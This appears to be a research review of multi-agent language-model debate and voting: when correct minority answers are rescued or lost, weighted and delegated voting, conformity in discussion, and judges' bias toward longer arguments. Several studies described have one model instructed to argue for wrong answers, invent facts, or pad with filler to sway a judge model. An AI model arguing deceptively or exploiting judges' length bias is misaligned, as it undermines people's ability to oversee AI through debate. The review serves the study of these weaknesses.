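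Executed programs were the safest source. With five in agreement, there were 2.8 rescues and 0.7 regressions per 100 cases; with six, there were 2.6 rescues and no regressions. A side experiment with gpt-oss-20b suggests that running the code matters. Executing the model's programs raised accuracy by 3.3 points, but when the model only predicted what the same programs would print, it never overturned a vote. That result rests on only five distinct problems. A program can also run without errors but solve the wrong problem, so execution checks the arithmetic but not the model's understanding of the question.

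Rescues were most common with a more accurate second model, at about 9 per 100 cases, compared with about 0.5 regressions. But no pairing showed a clear improvement over using its better model alone. The weakest of the three models scored 69.6% by itself and 83.6% with help from the strongest. A vote over the same eight responses from the strongest model scored 84.0%, without the weakest model's 16 responses.

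This is a serious objection to much of the research on rescuing minority answers. A method can recover many buried answers simply because it adds a better solver, which may have happened with the arbiter that read drawings of molecules. But Ma and Zhang's evidence covers only three models and one kind of problem. In proof review, a weaker model can help by finding a flaw that the stronger one missed, and a test of final answers can't measure that benefit.

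### Weighted and delegated votes

A vote can also favour some minorities by giving better models more weight. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, derive the best weights for models that err independently. A model that is right with probability x on questions with K options gets this weight:

weight = log((K − 1) × x ÷ (1 − x))

With two options, a model that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 70% of the time gets 0.85. The better model should therefore outvote two of the less accurate models but not three. If all the models are equally accurate, the best rule is an ordinary majority vote.

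Models' accuracy is usually unknown, so Ai and colleagues estimate it from how often the models agree and use the estimates to weight the votes. With four fairly strong models, the weighted vote beat the majority vote by 0.5 to 1.5 points across three datasets, though on one of them the best single model scored higher than any combination. On the questions from that dataset where at least two of the four models had chosen the same wrong answer, weighting raised the score only from 17.2% to 24.8%. Kohli based the weights on known correct answers, which added 0.2 points on MNLI and nothing on the other three datasets.

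Weights can also depend on the question. In the medical case from the beginning, the question was about a brain scan, and the agents playing a cardiologist and an internist outvoted the one playing a radiologist. Giving the radiologist more weight would have produced the right answer. But all three specialists in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* were the same model instructed to play different roles, so justifying the extra weight would require evidence that the radiologist instruction improves accuracy.

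Answers can also be weighted by each model's confidence. Zhang and colleagues do this by multiplying the probabilities that the models give to each option. Suppose there are two options, A and B. If two models give A 55% and a third gives it 5%, the product is 0.015 for A and 0.19 for B, so B is chosen even though two of the three models favor A. This method is right if the models' knowledge is independent and their confidence is accurate. If they share a misconception, multiplying counts it several times.

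Delegated voting instead uses confidence to decide how much of its vote each voter passes to others. In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) drew 128 responses per question from a small model and divided them into 16 groups, which acted as voters. A group whose responses agreed kept most of its vote for its own answer. A divided group passed more of its vote to groups with similar reasoning, which could pass it on again.

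On one philosophy question, this overturned a wrong majority of ten to six. The ten groups had reached their answer by unrelated routes, while the six had reasoned alike. For two camps, Sakai and colleagues show that delegation overturns a majority when:

n × (r₁ × λ₁ − r₂ × λ₂) > lead in votes

Here n is the number of voters, and camp 1 is the majority. For each camp, r is the share of its vote that it passes on divided by the share it keeps, and λ is the fraction of the passed-on share that goes to the other camp. For the philosophy question, the left side is 16 × (2.49 × 0.534 − 2.06 × 0.481) ≈ 5.4, which is more than the lead of four votes.

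Over 12,032 questions, delegation raised accuracy from 40.7% to 42.2%. Excluding questions where one answer dominated, it corrected 366 answers marked wrong under majority voting and got 185 wrong that majority voting had right. Part of the gain may come from breaking ties, because the comparison marked every tied majority vote as wrong. The method also fails when the model is more consistent in its wrong answer than in its right one, as it was on an engineering question where the vote split seven to seven. Similar reasoning can come from a shared mistake as easily as from a sound argument, and the formula has no term for which answer is correct.

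### What evidence would settle the question

The studies so far measure different things. Kohli and Li and colleagues mostly compare models with human opinion, and *Minority Sentinel* counts minorities only after a discussion. A better test would record each model's answer before any discussion, on problems whose answers don't depend on a human majority. It would report how often a majority of the models gave the right answer, how often only a minority did, and how often none did, with separate figures for each size of split.

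A test on reviews of proofs and code would need real flaws whose locations experts have confirmed, mixed with sound work in realistic proportions. The important figure is the share of lone objections that are valid. It would also help to know how often a checker confirms a valid objection and how often it accepts a false one.

Researchers should fix the settings of any method for overturning votes before running it on the test questions. They should report how many wrong majority answers it corrects and how many right ones it overturns, and compare it with the best single model at the same cost. If that model does as well alone, there is little reason to combine models. The case for debate would be stronger if correct dissenters are common and a judge can identify them more accurately by reading the arguments than by solving the problem unaided. If judges succeed only after running a program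 or checking a specific step, the gain comes from the check, and the argument is useful mainly for showing where to look.

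## Does discussion move models toward the right answer or toward the majority?

When only one model in a peer debate has the right answer, the group can get it right only if that model persuades the others. One good argument may be enough if models weigh one another's arguments. But if they respond mostly to how many peers hold each answer, the dissenter will tend to switch to the majority's answer, and discussion would probably do no better than an immediate vote.

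### Why the average belief can stay where it is

Choi and colleagues explain the lack of progress in their debates with a simple mathematical model. In it, each copy of a language model keeps a count for every possible answer, and its chance of giving an answer is that answer's share of the total. After each round, the copy adds one to an answer's count for every reply that gave that answer, including its own.

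Suppose three copies each start with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so each has a 60% chance of being right. All three answer, read all three answers and update their counts:

| Copies that answer correctly | Probability | New counts (right, wrong) | New belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 3, 5 | 37.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 4, 4 | 50.0% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 5, 3 | 62.5% |
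| 3 | 21.6% | 6, 2 | 75.0% |

The four new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, average exactly 60%, the same as before. Mathematicians call a quantity a martingale if its expected next value always equals its present value, like a gambler's money in a fair game. The belief doesn't change on average because, on average, 60% of the answers a copy reads are right, which matches its current belief.

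The theorem requires each copy's belief to equal the average belief of the copies it reads, including itself. Identical copies that all read one another meet this condition. When the models differ, a weak one can gain by reading strong ones while a strong one loses. But Choi and colleagues show that a group-wide measure of belief is still a martingale.

Even when the theorem holds, discussion can make the copies less likely to believe a correct minority. In the example, when only one copy answers correctly, every copy's belief in the right answer falls from 60% to 50%. The average belief stays the same only because belief in the right answer rises when the majority is correct. The accuracy of the group's vote can also change. It falls from 64.8% on the first answers to 64.2% after one round of discussion, because the copies have read the same replies and are more likely to be wrong together.

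The key assumption is that a peer's reasons carry no weight beyond its answer. In the three-reviewer case, each page-long approval would add one to the count for "correct", and the counterexample at n = 40 would add one to the count for "incorrect". A reviewer that checked the counterexample by doing the multiplication would not update just by counting answers.

As evidence, Choi and colleagues report that the average accuracy of their five copies barely changed from round to round. This fits the theorem, but average accuracy would also stay about the same if the copies never changed their answers, or if good arguments corrected answers as often as peer pressure made them wrong.

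They also tried changing the rules of the debate. In one version, any copy that gave the right answer kept it for the rest of the debate. After five rounds, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 82.9% under this rule, compared with 70.8% in ordinary debate. Nobody could use this rule in practice, because it requires knowing the right answer. It also rewards luck, since a copy that is guessing gets a new chance every round and keeps its first correct guess. Two usable versions favoured the majority. In one, a copy kept its answer if it matched the previous round's majority, which averaged 75.2%. In the other, each copy adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time, which averaged 75.8%. Both were still below the 76.9% achieved by voting without discussion.

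### Three ways to break the balance

Several papers from 2026 accept the theorem and change the conditions behind it.

*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has each copy state its confidence from 0 to 10 and gives confident answers more weight. If confident answers are right more often than hesitant ones, the expected belief in the right answer rises. If every right answer in the example counted twice, the average belief in the right answer would rise from 60% to about 66% in one round. When only one copy is correct, the others' belief in the right answer would still fall, but to 56% instead of 50%.

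Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, add what they call private critique. After reading the debate, a copy assesses the arguments itself and adds further counts according to what it finds. The expected change is:

change in belief = δ ÷ (old total count + all counts added this round)

Here δ is the count that the critique adds to the right answer, minus what it would add if it followed the copy's present belief. Suppose the copy's belief in the right answer is 0.6 and the critique adds two counts, of which 1.6 on average go to the right answer. Following the present belief would add 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, so δ is 0.4. The old total is 5, and the round adds 2 counts from the critique and 3 from the replies, so belief rises by 0.4 ÷ 10, or four points. If the critique is worse than the copy's present belief, δ is negative and discussion lowers belief in the right answer.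 The gain also shrinks with each round because the counts are added to a larger total. The second round here adds only about two points.

Liu and colleagues train models for this skill. A model writes eight solutions to a problem, and the training program picks two with different answers, usually the two most common. The model then reads both solutions and earns a reward if its final answer is right. It trains on ordinary problem-solving at the same time.

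In *When Debate Helps*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to make it more likely that someone proposes the right answer, since a group can hardly recognise an answer that none of its members gives. They make hundreds of slightly different versions of a model by adding random noise to its weights, then choose four whose answers complement one another. Zhu and colleagues use a simpler method with the same aim. They sample ten answers and start the debate with the five most varied. For Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the share of questions with at least one right starting answer from 79% to 91%.

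The table shows the percentage of correct answers for each approach. The averages for confidence are calculated from the scores on six benchmarks.

| Change to the debate | Model | Vote | Ordinary debate | Changed debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3 | 70.3 | 75.5 |
| Stated confidence | Llama3.1-8B | 68.5 | 66.7 | 70.9 |
| Trained critique | Qwen3-8B | 56.7 | 53.6 | 61.6 |
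| Complementary versions | Qwen3-4B | 71.6 | 74.8 | 76.2 |
| Complementary versions | OLMo3-7B | 58.2 | 60.1 | 61.5 |

All of the changed debates beat the vote, but the comparisons are not equally fair.

The confidence method involves extra training, and the main comparison doesn't include a vote among the trained copies. Zhu and colleagues did train a second set of models to combine answers without using confidence. When both sets started from varied answers, the Qwen models that used confidence scored 2.0 points higher than those that didn't, and the Llama models scored 0.9 points higher. The method also depends on confidence tracking correctness, and language models often express high confidence in wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues train against this tendency but acknowledge that it could still undermine the weighting.

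For trained critique, the vote and the changed debate in the table both use the debate-trained model, and debate scored 4.9 points higher than the vote. With ordinary training, the vote scored 54.2% and debate lost 0.6 points. This is good evidence that training can change how models use their peers' arguments. But almost all of the gain came from three sets of competition problems, and debate added only 0.2 points on the general maths benchmark. The five copies also wrote ten responses in the debate and only five for the vote. A vote by the same trained model averaged 65.0%, higher than the debate, when it used 32 answers per competition problem and four per problem on the general benchmark. Liu and colleagues do not compare voting and debate at an equal number of responses, so a vote over ten answers might have closed some of the gap.

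Zhao and colleagues used a vote over 20 answers, so the vote and the debates had similar budgets. But most of debate's lead over the vote with Qwen3-4B comes from 60 moral questions, on which the vote scored 30%, ordinary debate 50% and the changed debate 63%. Without those questions, the vote averages 77.5%, ordinary debate 78.3% and the changed debate 78.1%. The results for OLMo3-7B don't depend on the moral questions, though the vote beat both kinds of debate on the two maths benchmarks.

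A better-controlled comparison supports a smaller gain. Zhao and colleagues applied the same final step, a vote with a judge to break ties, to the answers from each round. This scored 76.5% before any discussion and 78.5% after three rounds. The two-point gain came from the discussion, since everything else was the same.

### Do reasons count for more than the answer?

Zhao and colleagues also tested the assumption behind the theorem directly. They took debates in which at least one model had started with the right answer and another with a wrong one. They showed a model either a peer's correct reasoning or equally long incorrect reasoning, with every mention of the answer removed. If reasons had no influence, both kinds of reasoning should have had the same effect.

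In all four combinations of model and benchmark, the correct reasoning left the model more favourable to the right answer. Even the smallest average difference was equivalent to multiplying the odds of the right answer by about seven. The assumption is therefore false for Qwen3-4B and OLMo3-7B.

In a companion test, however, three short messages supporting the right answer raised accuracy from 32.5% to 65.5%. When the messages left out which answer they supported, accuracy was 31.5%. So naming an answer can strongly influence a model, and three peers who named the wrong answer could presumably mislead it. These models respond both to reasons and to how many peers support an answer, and the result of a debate depends on which influence is stronger.

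Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, use this kind of distinction to reconcile the martingale theorem with a rival theorem by Hu and colleagues (2025), which assumes that a hidden concept, such as the correct reading of a problem, governs the replies. Under the rival theorem, if at least one reply fits the true concept better than any false one (a "correct seed"), the models' expected accuracy rises in the next round. The two theorems are compatible because the seed carries information beyond its one vote. But the rival theorem assumes that models update on this information as they should, which has to be tested empirically.

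If discussion helps only in some cases, a system can save it for those. Yoa and colleagues have one model answer alone, then check the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answer. If these indicate little doubt, they keep the answer. Otherwise the model hears from one peer at a time, starting with a critic, and revises. On 500 maths problems, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 87.2% with this method, 86.4% with a vote over seven answers and 74.8% with ordinary debate. The method beat the vote by only four problems, but it used about a fifth as many tokens.

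A model's doubt was a useful sign that its answer might be wrong. Across two models, answers were right 85.5% of the time when the least certain word had a probability of at least 0.99, and 50.9% of the time when it was below 0.5. The method would still miss confident mistakes, because two reviewers who are wrongly sure that the lemma is true would never ask for the third review.

### Which way models change their answers

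Average accuracy can hide many changes in individual answers, so it helps to look at those changes directly. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* follows ten groups of three models through two rounds of debate. The groups combine GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker Mistral-7B in different proportions. Each model was told to treat the others' reasoning as additional advice and give an updated answer.

The vote after debate was less accurate than the vote before it in all ten groups on common-sense questions, in seven on a broad test of knowledge, and in four on school maths. The losses were largest where weak models were in the majority. For a group of one Llama and two Mistrals, accuracy on the knowledge test fell from 40.0% to 28.0%. For three copies of GPT-4o-mini, accuracy never changed by more than 0.8 points.

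More models changed from a right answer to a wrong one than from a wrong answer to a right one. A model was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other model agreed with it, and became less likely to do so with each additional model that agreed. Models that had held on to a right answer in the first round were also more likely to give it up in the second.

This looks like conformity, but the counts alone exaggerate it. If models are right 80% of the time and change their minds equally often whether right or wrong, four times as many changes will go from right to wrong as from wrong to right, because more answers start out right. A lone right answer may also come from a model that was guessing and might well answer differently if just asked again.

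The researchers tried to reduce the effect by telling the models that they would score a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. The harmful changes did not fall significantly, and in many cases they increased. Such an instruction doesn't help if a model can't tell which of two arguments is sound.

Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, call the same pattern a "tyranny of the majority". According to the summary of their work in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, when most of the models give the same answer, the minority tends to adopt it whether or not it is right. Estornell and Liu also argue on theoretical grounds that a mixture of abilities should improve debate. The losses in the mixed groups count against that prediction, although the group with one model of each kind gained 5.6 points on the knowledge test and 3.4 on school maths.

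The results of Zhao and colleagues show rescue and loss happening together. In one experiment, four versions of Qwen3-4B debated 300 questions for five rounds:

| | Before discussion | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Questions where the vote was right | 217 | 229 |
| Questions where at least one version was right | 252 | 229 |

After discussion, the vote got 12 more questions right. But on at least 23 questions, some version gave the right answer at first and none did by the end. Wherever any version was still right, the group was right too. Anyone who wants to check dissenting answers should therefore save the first round, because the final answers may no longer include them.

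### Why other models hardly change at all

*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) reports instead that models mostly kept their first choices. Groups of two or three models debated 50 survey questions on political and social issues, such as whether a university education matters more for boys than for girls. Some groups were copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, some were three GPT-5.6 models, and some were models from three developers. In every setting, between 92.2% and 96.6% of final choices matched the first ones.

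The models' tone changed much more than their choices. They expressed strong agreement with the other speaker in 71% to 96% of replies when told to look for common ground, but in 10% to 19% when told to test each position rigorously. Qian then secretly told one speaker to oppose whatever the other had said. The other speaker usually pushed back, and changed its choice in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% without the forced opposition.

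One reason may be that a model sticks to what it has already written. Qwen3.8-27B gave the option it later chose an average probability of 46% before it had stated any view, and 93% once its answer was part of the conversation. Arguments after that hardly changed the probability, though they did lead the model to rate its earlier reasons lower. Under forced opposition, its rating of its earlier statement fell from 6.8 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale.

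When models did switch, they had usually agreed with a peer's objection first. When a model strongly agreed with an objection, it changed its choice every time in the groups of GPT-5.6 models and 55% of the time in the mixed groups. Each kind of group had only 16 to 20 such exchanges, so the exact rates are uncertain.

The two studies differ in almost every respect that could matter:

| | *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* | Qian |
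|---|---|---|
| Models | Three small or mid-sized models from 2023–24 | Five models from 2026 |
| Questions | Have a right answer | Ask for an opinion |
| Instruction | Use the others' reasoning as advice and update | Reply to one argument, then restate a choice |
| Main measure | Changes from right to wrong and back | Whether the choice changed at all |

The type of question probably explains much of the difference. When a peer points out a wrong step in a maths problem, a model that sees the mistake has to change its answer, but on a question of opinion it can accept a criticism of its reasons and keep its conclusion. In the debate about university education, two models chose "completely disagree", argued about whether university suits everyone, and ended with the same choice. Many of these debates, like that one, began with little disagreement, so there was often no majority to conform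 to.

A model told to produce an "updated answer" may also treat its first answer as wrong because of that wording. Newer models may be less likely to change their answers, too. Neither study varied one of these conditions while holding the others fixed, so the separate effect of each is unknown.

A correct minority loses the vote after discussion, just as it would have before, whether the dissenters conform or the majority keeps its wrong answer. Because Qian's questions have no right answers, the study can't show whether the few changes were improvements.

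### Speaking order

In the usual form of peer debate, all the models answer at the same time, but order can still matter because each model reads the other replies in some sequence. Liu and colleagues therefore shuffled the two solutions in their training examples. The most common answer is more often right, so if it had always come first, the model could have learned to pick the first solution without reading either. Zhu and colleagues point out that the counting model of Choi and colleagues leaves out order effects.

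In the one direct test, the order in which the leading model consulted its peers had almost no effect. Yoa and colleagues shuffled that order and repeated the 500 maths problems three times. Accuracy averaged 86.9%, compared with 87.2% for the usual order, a difference of one or two problems. But in that system one model makes the decision and hears from its peers one at a time, only when it is unsure. The result is therefore weak evidence about a debate in which a confident first speaker could influence everyone who follows.

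### Whether larger models discuss better

Some evidence suggests that larger or newer models gain more from discussion, perhaps because they can better tell a sound argument from a faulty one. In debates run by Zhao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B gained almost nothing over the vote, as the martingale theorem predicts, while the newer Qwen3-4B gained in every round. The two models are close in size, so better training probably explains the difference. Liu and colleagues found that debate training produced a gain over the vote of 1.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter model, 3.5 for a 4-billion one and 4.9 for an 8-billion one. A 2026 study of legal questions also found that large models did better by consensus and small ones by voting.

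But ability alone is not enough. Gemini 2.0 Flash is more capable than any of the models in the last paragraph's debates, yet ordinary debate lowered its score on the 500 maths problems from 80.0% for a single answer to 74.8%. GPT-4.1-mini scored 73.0% alone on the same problems and 73.8% with either debate or a vote. A developer would need to test a strong model on the task to know whether it discusses well.

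### The two rates that would decide the matter

Zhao and colleagues break down the effect of discussion into three parts:

gain over the vote = H × R + N × I − V × L

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| H | Share of questions where some model is right but the vote is wrong |
| R | How often discussion rescues those questions |
| N | Share of questions where no model is right at first |
| I | How often discussion produces a right answer to those |
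| V | Share of questions where the vote is right |
| L | How often discussion spoils those |

In the experiment with 300 questions, 35 had a correct minority, so H was 11.7%. If discussion turned no correct votes wrong and produced no new correct answers, the gain of 12 questions means it led the group to the right answer in about a third of those 35 cases. The true rate could be higher or lower, because the gain is the net result of all three effects.

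R also describes the outcome for a whole group. To find out what moves the individual models, researchers would need to measure, in cases that start with a correct minority, how often a model with the right answer abandons it and how often a model with a wrong answer adopts the right one. Suppose one model of three is right and each model changes its answer independently. If the correct model abandons the right answer 40% of the time and each of the others adopts it 20% of the time, the group ends with a correct majority in about 23% of such cases, while a vote without discussion would get none of them right.

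Whether this gain is worthwhile depends on how often discussion overturns correct majorities. If the minority is right in only one split in four and the majority is right in the other three, the gain vanishes once discussion overturns about 8% of those correct majorities. An evaluation therefore also needs to measure the same two rates when the lone model is wrong. If the majority adopts a lone wrong answer as readily as a lone right one, the models are responding to something other than the quality of the argument.

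Researchers would also have to ask each model the question again without showing it any replies, because some answers change even then. Qian cites work by Hao and colleagues (2026) that compares models reconsidering alone, seeing only their peers' positions, and seeing their peers' full reasoning. The same comparison on proofs and code, in cases where a minority of models is right, would show how much of the change in answers comes from the arguments and how much from the number of models on each side.

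## Do longer arguments win even when they are wrong?

Even when a correct dissenter is heard, it must still persuade whoever decides, and its argument may be one line against several pages. Several experiments show that extra length can sway a judge toward a wrong answer, in one case even when the extra text was meaningless. The effect is large for some judges and absent for others. Most of the experiments lengthen an argument by adding content, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect comes from length itself.

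### Why a longer argument might persuade

Length is often a reasonable sign of effort or competence in human writing, because careful work tends to take more space. It is a much weaker sign of care in a language model's writing, because the model can produce two pages almost as easily as one line.

A longer argument can also contain more reasons. If a judge gives each reason a little weight and adds the weights, five weak reasons may outweigh one decisive counterexample. In the three-reviewer case, each value of n that an approver tests looks like a bit more support for the lemma, but one failure disproves it even after forty successes.

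A third possibility is that a long argument makes more claims than the judge can check. Suppose one step is false and the judge has time to check three steps at random. The judge will check the false step 60% of the time if the argument has five steps, but 6% if it has fifty. An obfuscated argument is the extreme case, where neither the judge nor the opponent can find the flaw with reasonable effort.

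These explanations predict different results. If the judge treats length as a sign of effort, padding should help right and wrong arguments alike. If the judge adds up the reasons on each side, padding should do nothing, while new reasons should help until the opponent answers them. If the judge can check only a limited number of claims, length should mainly help wrong arguments, because it makes their flaws harder to find.

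### A toy model of length against correctness

A small model shows how correctness and length could trade off. Its numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a judge chooses between one right and one wrong argument, and that:

log-odds of choosing the right argument = 1 − ½ × ln(length of the wrong argument ÷ length of the right one)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the probability that the judge chooses the right argument divided by the probability that it chooses the wrong one. Correctness adds 1 to the log-odds, so the judge chooses the right argument 73% of the time when both have the same length. Length adds half the logarithm of the right argument's length divided by the wrong argument's length, so each doubling of the wrong argument's length lowers the log-odds by a fixed amount.

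| Length of the wrong argument, compared with the right one | Judge chooses the right argument |
|---|---|
| Half as long | 79% |
| Equal | 73% |
| Twice as long | 66% |
| 4 times as long | 58% |
| 7.4 times as long | 50% |
| 20 times as long | 38% |

The judge is equally likely to choose either argument when half the logarithm of the length ratio equals 1, which means the longer argument is e² ≈ 7.4 times as long as the shorter one. A 500-word page is about 33 times as long as a 15-word objection, so this judge would choose the objection only 32% of the time.

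How much longer a wrong argument must be to be equally likely to win depends heavily on how well the judge recognises a correct argument. The required length ratio is e raised to the power of the correctness weight divided by the length weight. If the correctness weight is 3 instead of 1, the judge is right 95% of the time when the arguments are equally long, and the wrong argument has to be about 400 times as long to draw level. Similarly, the length of the approvals hardly matters to a judge who has multiplied 41 by 41 to check the answer.

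The table also shows that a length bias helps whenever the right argument is the longer one. Its effect on a judge's overall accuracy depends on whether the right or the wrong side usually writes more. A judge could have a strong length bias and still score well on a test where the right arguments tend to be longer.

In the model, length is a separate influence that adds to or subtracts from the effect of correctness, which fits the first explanation best. If a judge runs out of checks, length instead reduces the effect of correctness. That alone would lower the judge's accuracy to 50%, the same as guessing, but no further.

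### Meaningless text can persuade a small model

*Reasoning or Rambling?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) separates the effect of length from that of content most cleanly. The researchers took multiple-choice questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered correctly and had another small model, Hunyuan-7B, write a message arguing for a wrong option. Qwen then read the message, presented as coming from a fellow participant, and replied with a single letter.

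Hunyuan is a reasoning model, so it writes out its thinking before its message. Qwen switched to the wrong option 46.3% of the time when it received only the message, and 65.8% of the time when it also received the thinking. To find out why, Zhao and colleagues replaced the thinking with other text of the same length, which averaged 362 tokens. They also tried fixed lengths from 20 to 1,000 tokens.

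| Text added to the message | 20 tokens | 100 tokens | Same length as the thinking | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A blank filler symbol, repeated | 47.0% | 52.5% | 62.3% | 67.8% |
| Random tokens | 54.7% | 59.2% | 61.6% | 66.2% |
| The conclusion, repeated | 62.3% | 66.7% | 70.9% | 77.1% |

Blank filler was nearly as persuasive as the real thinking. It contains no reasons and no claims to check, so neither of those explanations can account for its effect.

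Repeating the conclusion led to even more switching, but the repetition itself may not be the reason. When Zhao and colleagues kept the total length at 362 tokens and varied how many times the conclusion appeared among the filler, the switch rate was about 73% with either one appearance or ten. Restating the wrong answer once did have an effect, since even 20 tokens of it raised the rate from 46.3% to 62.3%.

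Content still mattered in one condition. When the researchers replaced Hunyuan's thinking with Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking on the same question, Qwen switched only 32.4% of the time, less often than with no thinking at all. They attribute the lower rate to flawed or conflicting reasoning. More specifically, the thinking from Gemini, the stronger model, may sometimes have identified the option as wrong, which would have given Qwen a reason to keep its answer.

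The filler may simply interfere with the model. The question comes first in the prompt, so a long message puts more text between the question and the point where Qwen has to answer. That could weaken the question's influence without making the message seem better argued. It seems less likely that Qwen treats length as a sign of effort, because a row of blank symbols shows little effort.

Testing filler in messages that argue for the right option would help to settle this. If filler makes Qwen more likely to accept those messages too, then it increases the last speaker's influence whether or not that speaker is right. Zhao and colleagues used only wrong targets in the filler tests. They also always placed the right answer at option A and the wrong one at option D, and they acknowledge that swapping these positions changes the switching rates.

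The filler tests used one pair of 7-billion-parameter models, and Qwen could not reason before answering. In the wider experiment, which paired seven models with one another, readers that could think first were harder to mislead. When the persuader's thinking was visible, letting the reader think lowered the rate of switching to a wrong answer by an average of 10.4 percentage points. A judge that works through the question is therefore probably less swayed by padding than Qwen was in the filler tests.

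### One long reply among five

Real arguments get longer by adding meaningful sentences. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026), a model read replies from five peers and then gave a final answer. Four peers tried to answer correctly, each with a one-sentence reason. The fifth was told to argue for a particular wrong answer, at lengths from one sentence to three paragraphs. All six were copies of the same model, either Qwen2.5-7B or Qwen2.5-14B.

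The largest effects came from questions about people's gender or race in BBQ, a benchmark that tests for stereotyping. Each question has one version in which the passage settles the answer and another in which the right reply is that nobody can tell. The table covers the race questions in which the passage settles the answer.

| Misleading reply | 7B: average words | 7B: accuracy | 14B: average words | 14B: accuracy |
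|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 41 | 85.8% | 58 | 91.4% |
| Three sentences | 54 | 86.4% | 79 | 89.1% |
| Five sentences | 71 | 85.3% | 118 | 86.5% |
| One paragraph | 99 | 83.9% | 112 | 86.0% |
| Three paragraphs | 178 | 82.7% | 253 | 81.2% |

The larger model lost about ten points and the smaller one about three. Results were similar on the questions about gender. When the passage left the answer open, the smaller model lost about four points and the larger one almost nothing.

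On the questions that the passage settles, the larger model's losses correspond roughly to length weights in the toy model of 0.34 for gender and 0.61 for race, so the invented value of one half is in a realistic range for this judge. The smaller model's weights are 0.11 and 0.16, respectively. On academic questions and on choosing software tools, neither model lost more than 2.7 points, and many of the weights are close to zero. A single figure for length bias would therefore be misleading even for two models from the same family.

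The more capable model was harmed more by its misleading peer, but that peer was also more capable and wrote longer replies, so the two models did not face the same test. The questions may also matter, because the misleading peer sometimes argues that a passage doesn't settle the answer when it does, and a cautious reader may find that argument hard to dismiss.

In one published example, a man who has just started counselling and a woman who is an experienced therapist come to a crisis centre. The question is who provides counselling. Several peers gave short, correct reasons for choosing the woman. One wrote five sentences to say that the passage didn't give enough information, and the deciding model gave the same answer. Ko and colleagues take this as proof that verbosity alone can override the evidence. However, the deciding model's stated reason was that the passage never states outright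 that the woman counsels anyone. That reason comes from the argument's content and would have fit in one sentence.

The same problem affects the whole experiment, because the misleading peer was allowed to invent facts and sources, and three paragraphs can hold more inventions than one sentence. The results show that a longer misleading argument can do more damage, but any of the three explanations for this could still be correct.

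A longer argument also harmed the larger model less than a second misleading peer did. With one misleading peer, three paragraphs cut its accuracy on the race questions from 91.4% to 81.2%. With two misleading peers writing only one sentence each, accuracy fell to 73.4%.

### When both sides can write more

Giving both sides more room keeps the ratio of their lengths at 1, so the judge's accuracy in the toy model doesn't change. If a real judge's accuracy does change, the total amount of text must affect how well the judge recognises the right argument.

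Agarwal and Khanna (2025) ran this kind of test in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, using questions that invite common misconceptions. One copy of a model explained the right answer, another defended a false one, and a third judged the debate. Both sides had the same word limit, which ranged from 30 to 300 words. They tested five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

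The researchers measured the share of the judge's total confidence that went to wrong verdicts:

confidence-weighted error = sum of confidence in wrong verdicts ÷ sum of confidence in all verdicts

By this measure, most of the models did best with a limit of 90 to 120 words. Above that, Mistral 7B got worse, two other models got slightly worse by 300 words, and Phi-4 14B stayed fairly steady. Agarwal and Khanna suggest that very short answers leave out details the judge needs, while long ones give the false side more room for rhetoric.

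This is plausible, but the design can't confirm it. The side with the right answer had to stay neutral, while the false side had instructions to be forceful and emotional, and neither could reply to the other. Extra words may have helped only because they let the false side make more emotional appeals. The measure can also rise either because the judge makes more mistakes or because it becomes more confident in the same ones. The results are better evidence that the total length of a debate matters than that 90 to 120 words is a good limit.

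Some evidence also suggests that judges lose track of long debates. Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, asked four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, to rank the arguments in a debate by strength. They compared these rankings with those of a formula that raises an argument's score for each supporting argument and lowers it for each attacking one. With the most detailed prompts, the average correlation was 0.43 for a jury scene with 11 arguments, but 0.28 for one with 33 and 0.33 for one with 39.

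The drop fits the idea that judges run out of checks. But the scenes differed in more than length. The formula also scores an argument by its place in the debate, so a true argument can score badly if the other speakers attack it. Sanayei and colleagues also found that the length of individual arguments biased the models' rankings, and that better prompting reduced this bias.

### Some judges like padding and others don't

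Judges may also favour longer text when the answers differ only in style. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, compared five models as judges on 50 pairs of answers. Each pair consisted of an answer and a version about 2.8 times as long on average, which added elaboration but no new facts. An unbiased judge should call each pair a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer, minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one.

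| Judge | Bias toward the longer answer | Same result in pairs, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | 22 more for the longer |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 20 more for the longer |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 12 more for the longer |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 2 more for the shorter |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 6 more for the shorter |

Claude Sonnet 4 appears to penalise padding, but a difference of six pairs could easily be chance. Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred longer answers by too large a margin to dismiss as chance. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all of the expansions, so its style, and not only length, may have influenced the two Gemini judges.

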